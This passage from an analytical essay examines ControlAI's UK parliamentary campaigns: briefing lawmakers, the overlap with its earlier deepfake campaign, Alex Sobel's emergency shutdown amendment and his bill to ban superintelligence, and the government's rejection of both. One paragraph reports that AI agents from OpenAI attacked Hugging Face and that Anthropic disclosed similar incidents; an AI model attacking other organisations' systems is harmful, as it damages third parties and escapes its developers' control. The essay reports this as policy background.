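In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she found people to brief. She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, which was slow, and then began emailing people without an introduction. She also asked those she met to suggest colleagues. By mid-May 2025, a third of the lawmakers she had briefed had signed. Her advice on outreach does not mention the deepfake supporters, but a search for people interested in AI would have found many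 of them anyway, so her account fits either explanation.

ControlAI could settle much of this by publishing the order in which it approached legislators and the names of those who refused. Researchers could then compare MPs who supported the deepfake campaign with similar MPs who had spoken about technology but never signed the first statement. If both groups agreed to meetings at the same rate, the earlier campaign probably made little difference.

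#### How past failures affected the briefings

The government's record on online harms also came up in the briefings. García Martínez found that the damage done by social media helped some parliamentarians see why they should act early on a technology. Others were defeatist and asked how anyone could control something as powerful as superintelligence when governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She answered that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, which was a reason to act now.

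A deepfake law that visibly worked might give politicians the confidence to pass stronger rules, but one that left nudification apps running could make them less confident, especially an MP who had put her name to it and then watched the Grok images spread.

### Alex Sobel's bill

The strongest individual case of carry-over is the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who is on both lists. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill that would have let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with him on it. The co-sponsors included John McDonnell, another supporter of both campaigns, but also the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, who had not signed the deepfake statement.

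In September Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage British security by making the authorities ineffective. It would also have ministers monitor and restrict resources that could contribute to such a system. Miotti and Wasil had wanted a milder form of this monitoring in 2024, with cloud companies checking their customers.

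In 2024 ControlAI also sought an MP to introduce its complete draft bill on deepfakes. It later found one, Sobel, to introduce a bill on superintelligence. But his bill followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Mondaq presents those events as the background to the bill. They are a more immediate reason for its timing than a statement Sobel had signed about two years earlier.

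*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the government had also rejected a kill switch, and the bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading on 13 November. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help.

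ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers, and AI companies on ministers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the figures do not record what anyone said, but they show how little access ControlAI had to the people who could have given Sobel's bill time in the Commons, even after two campaigns and with well over a hundred supporters.
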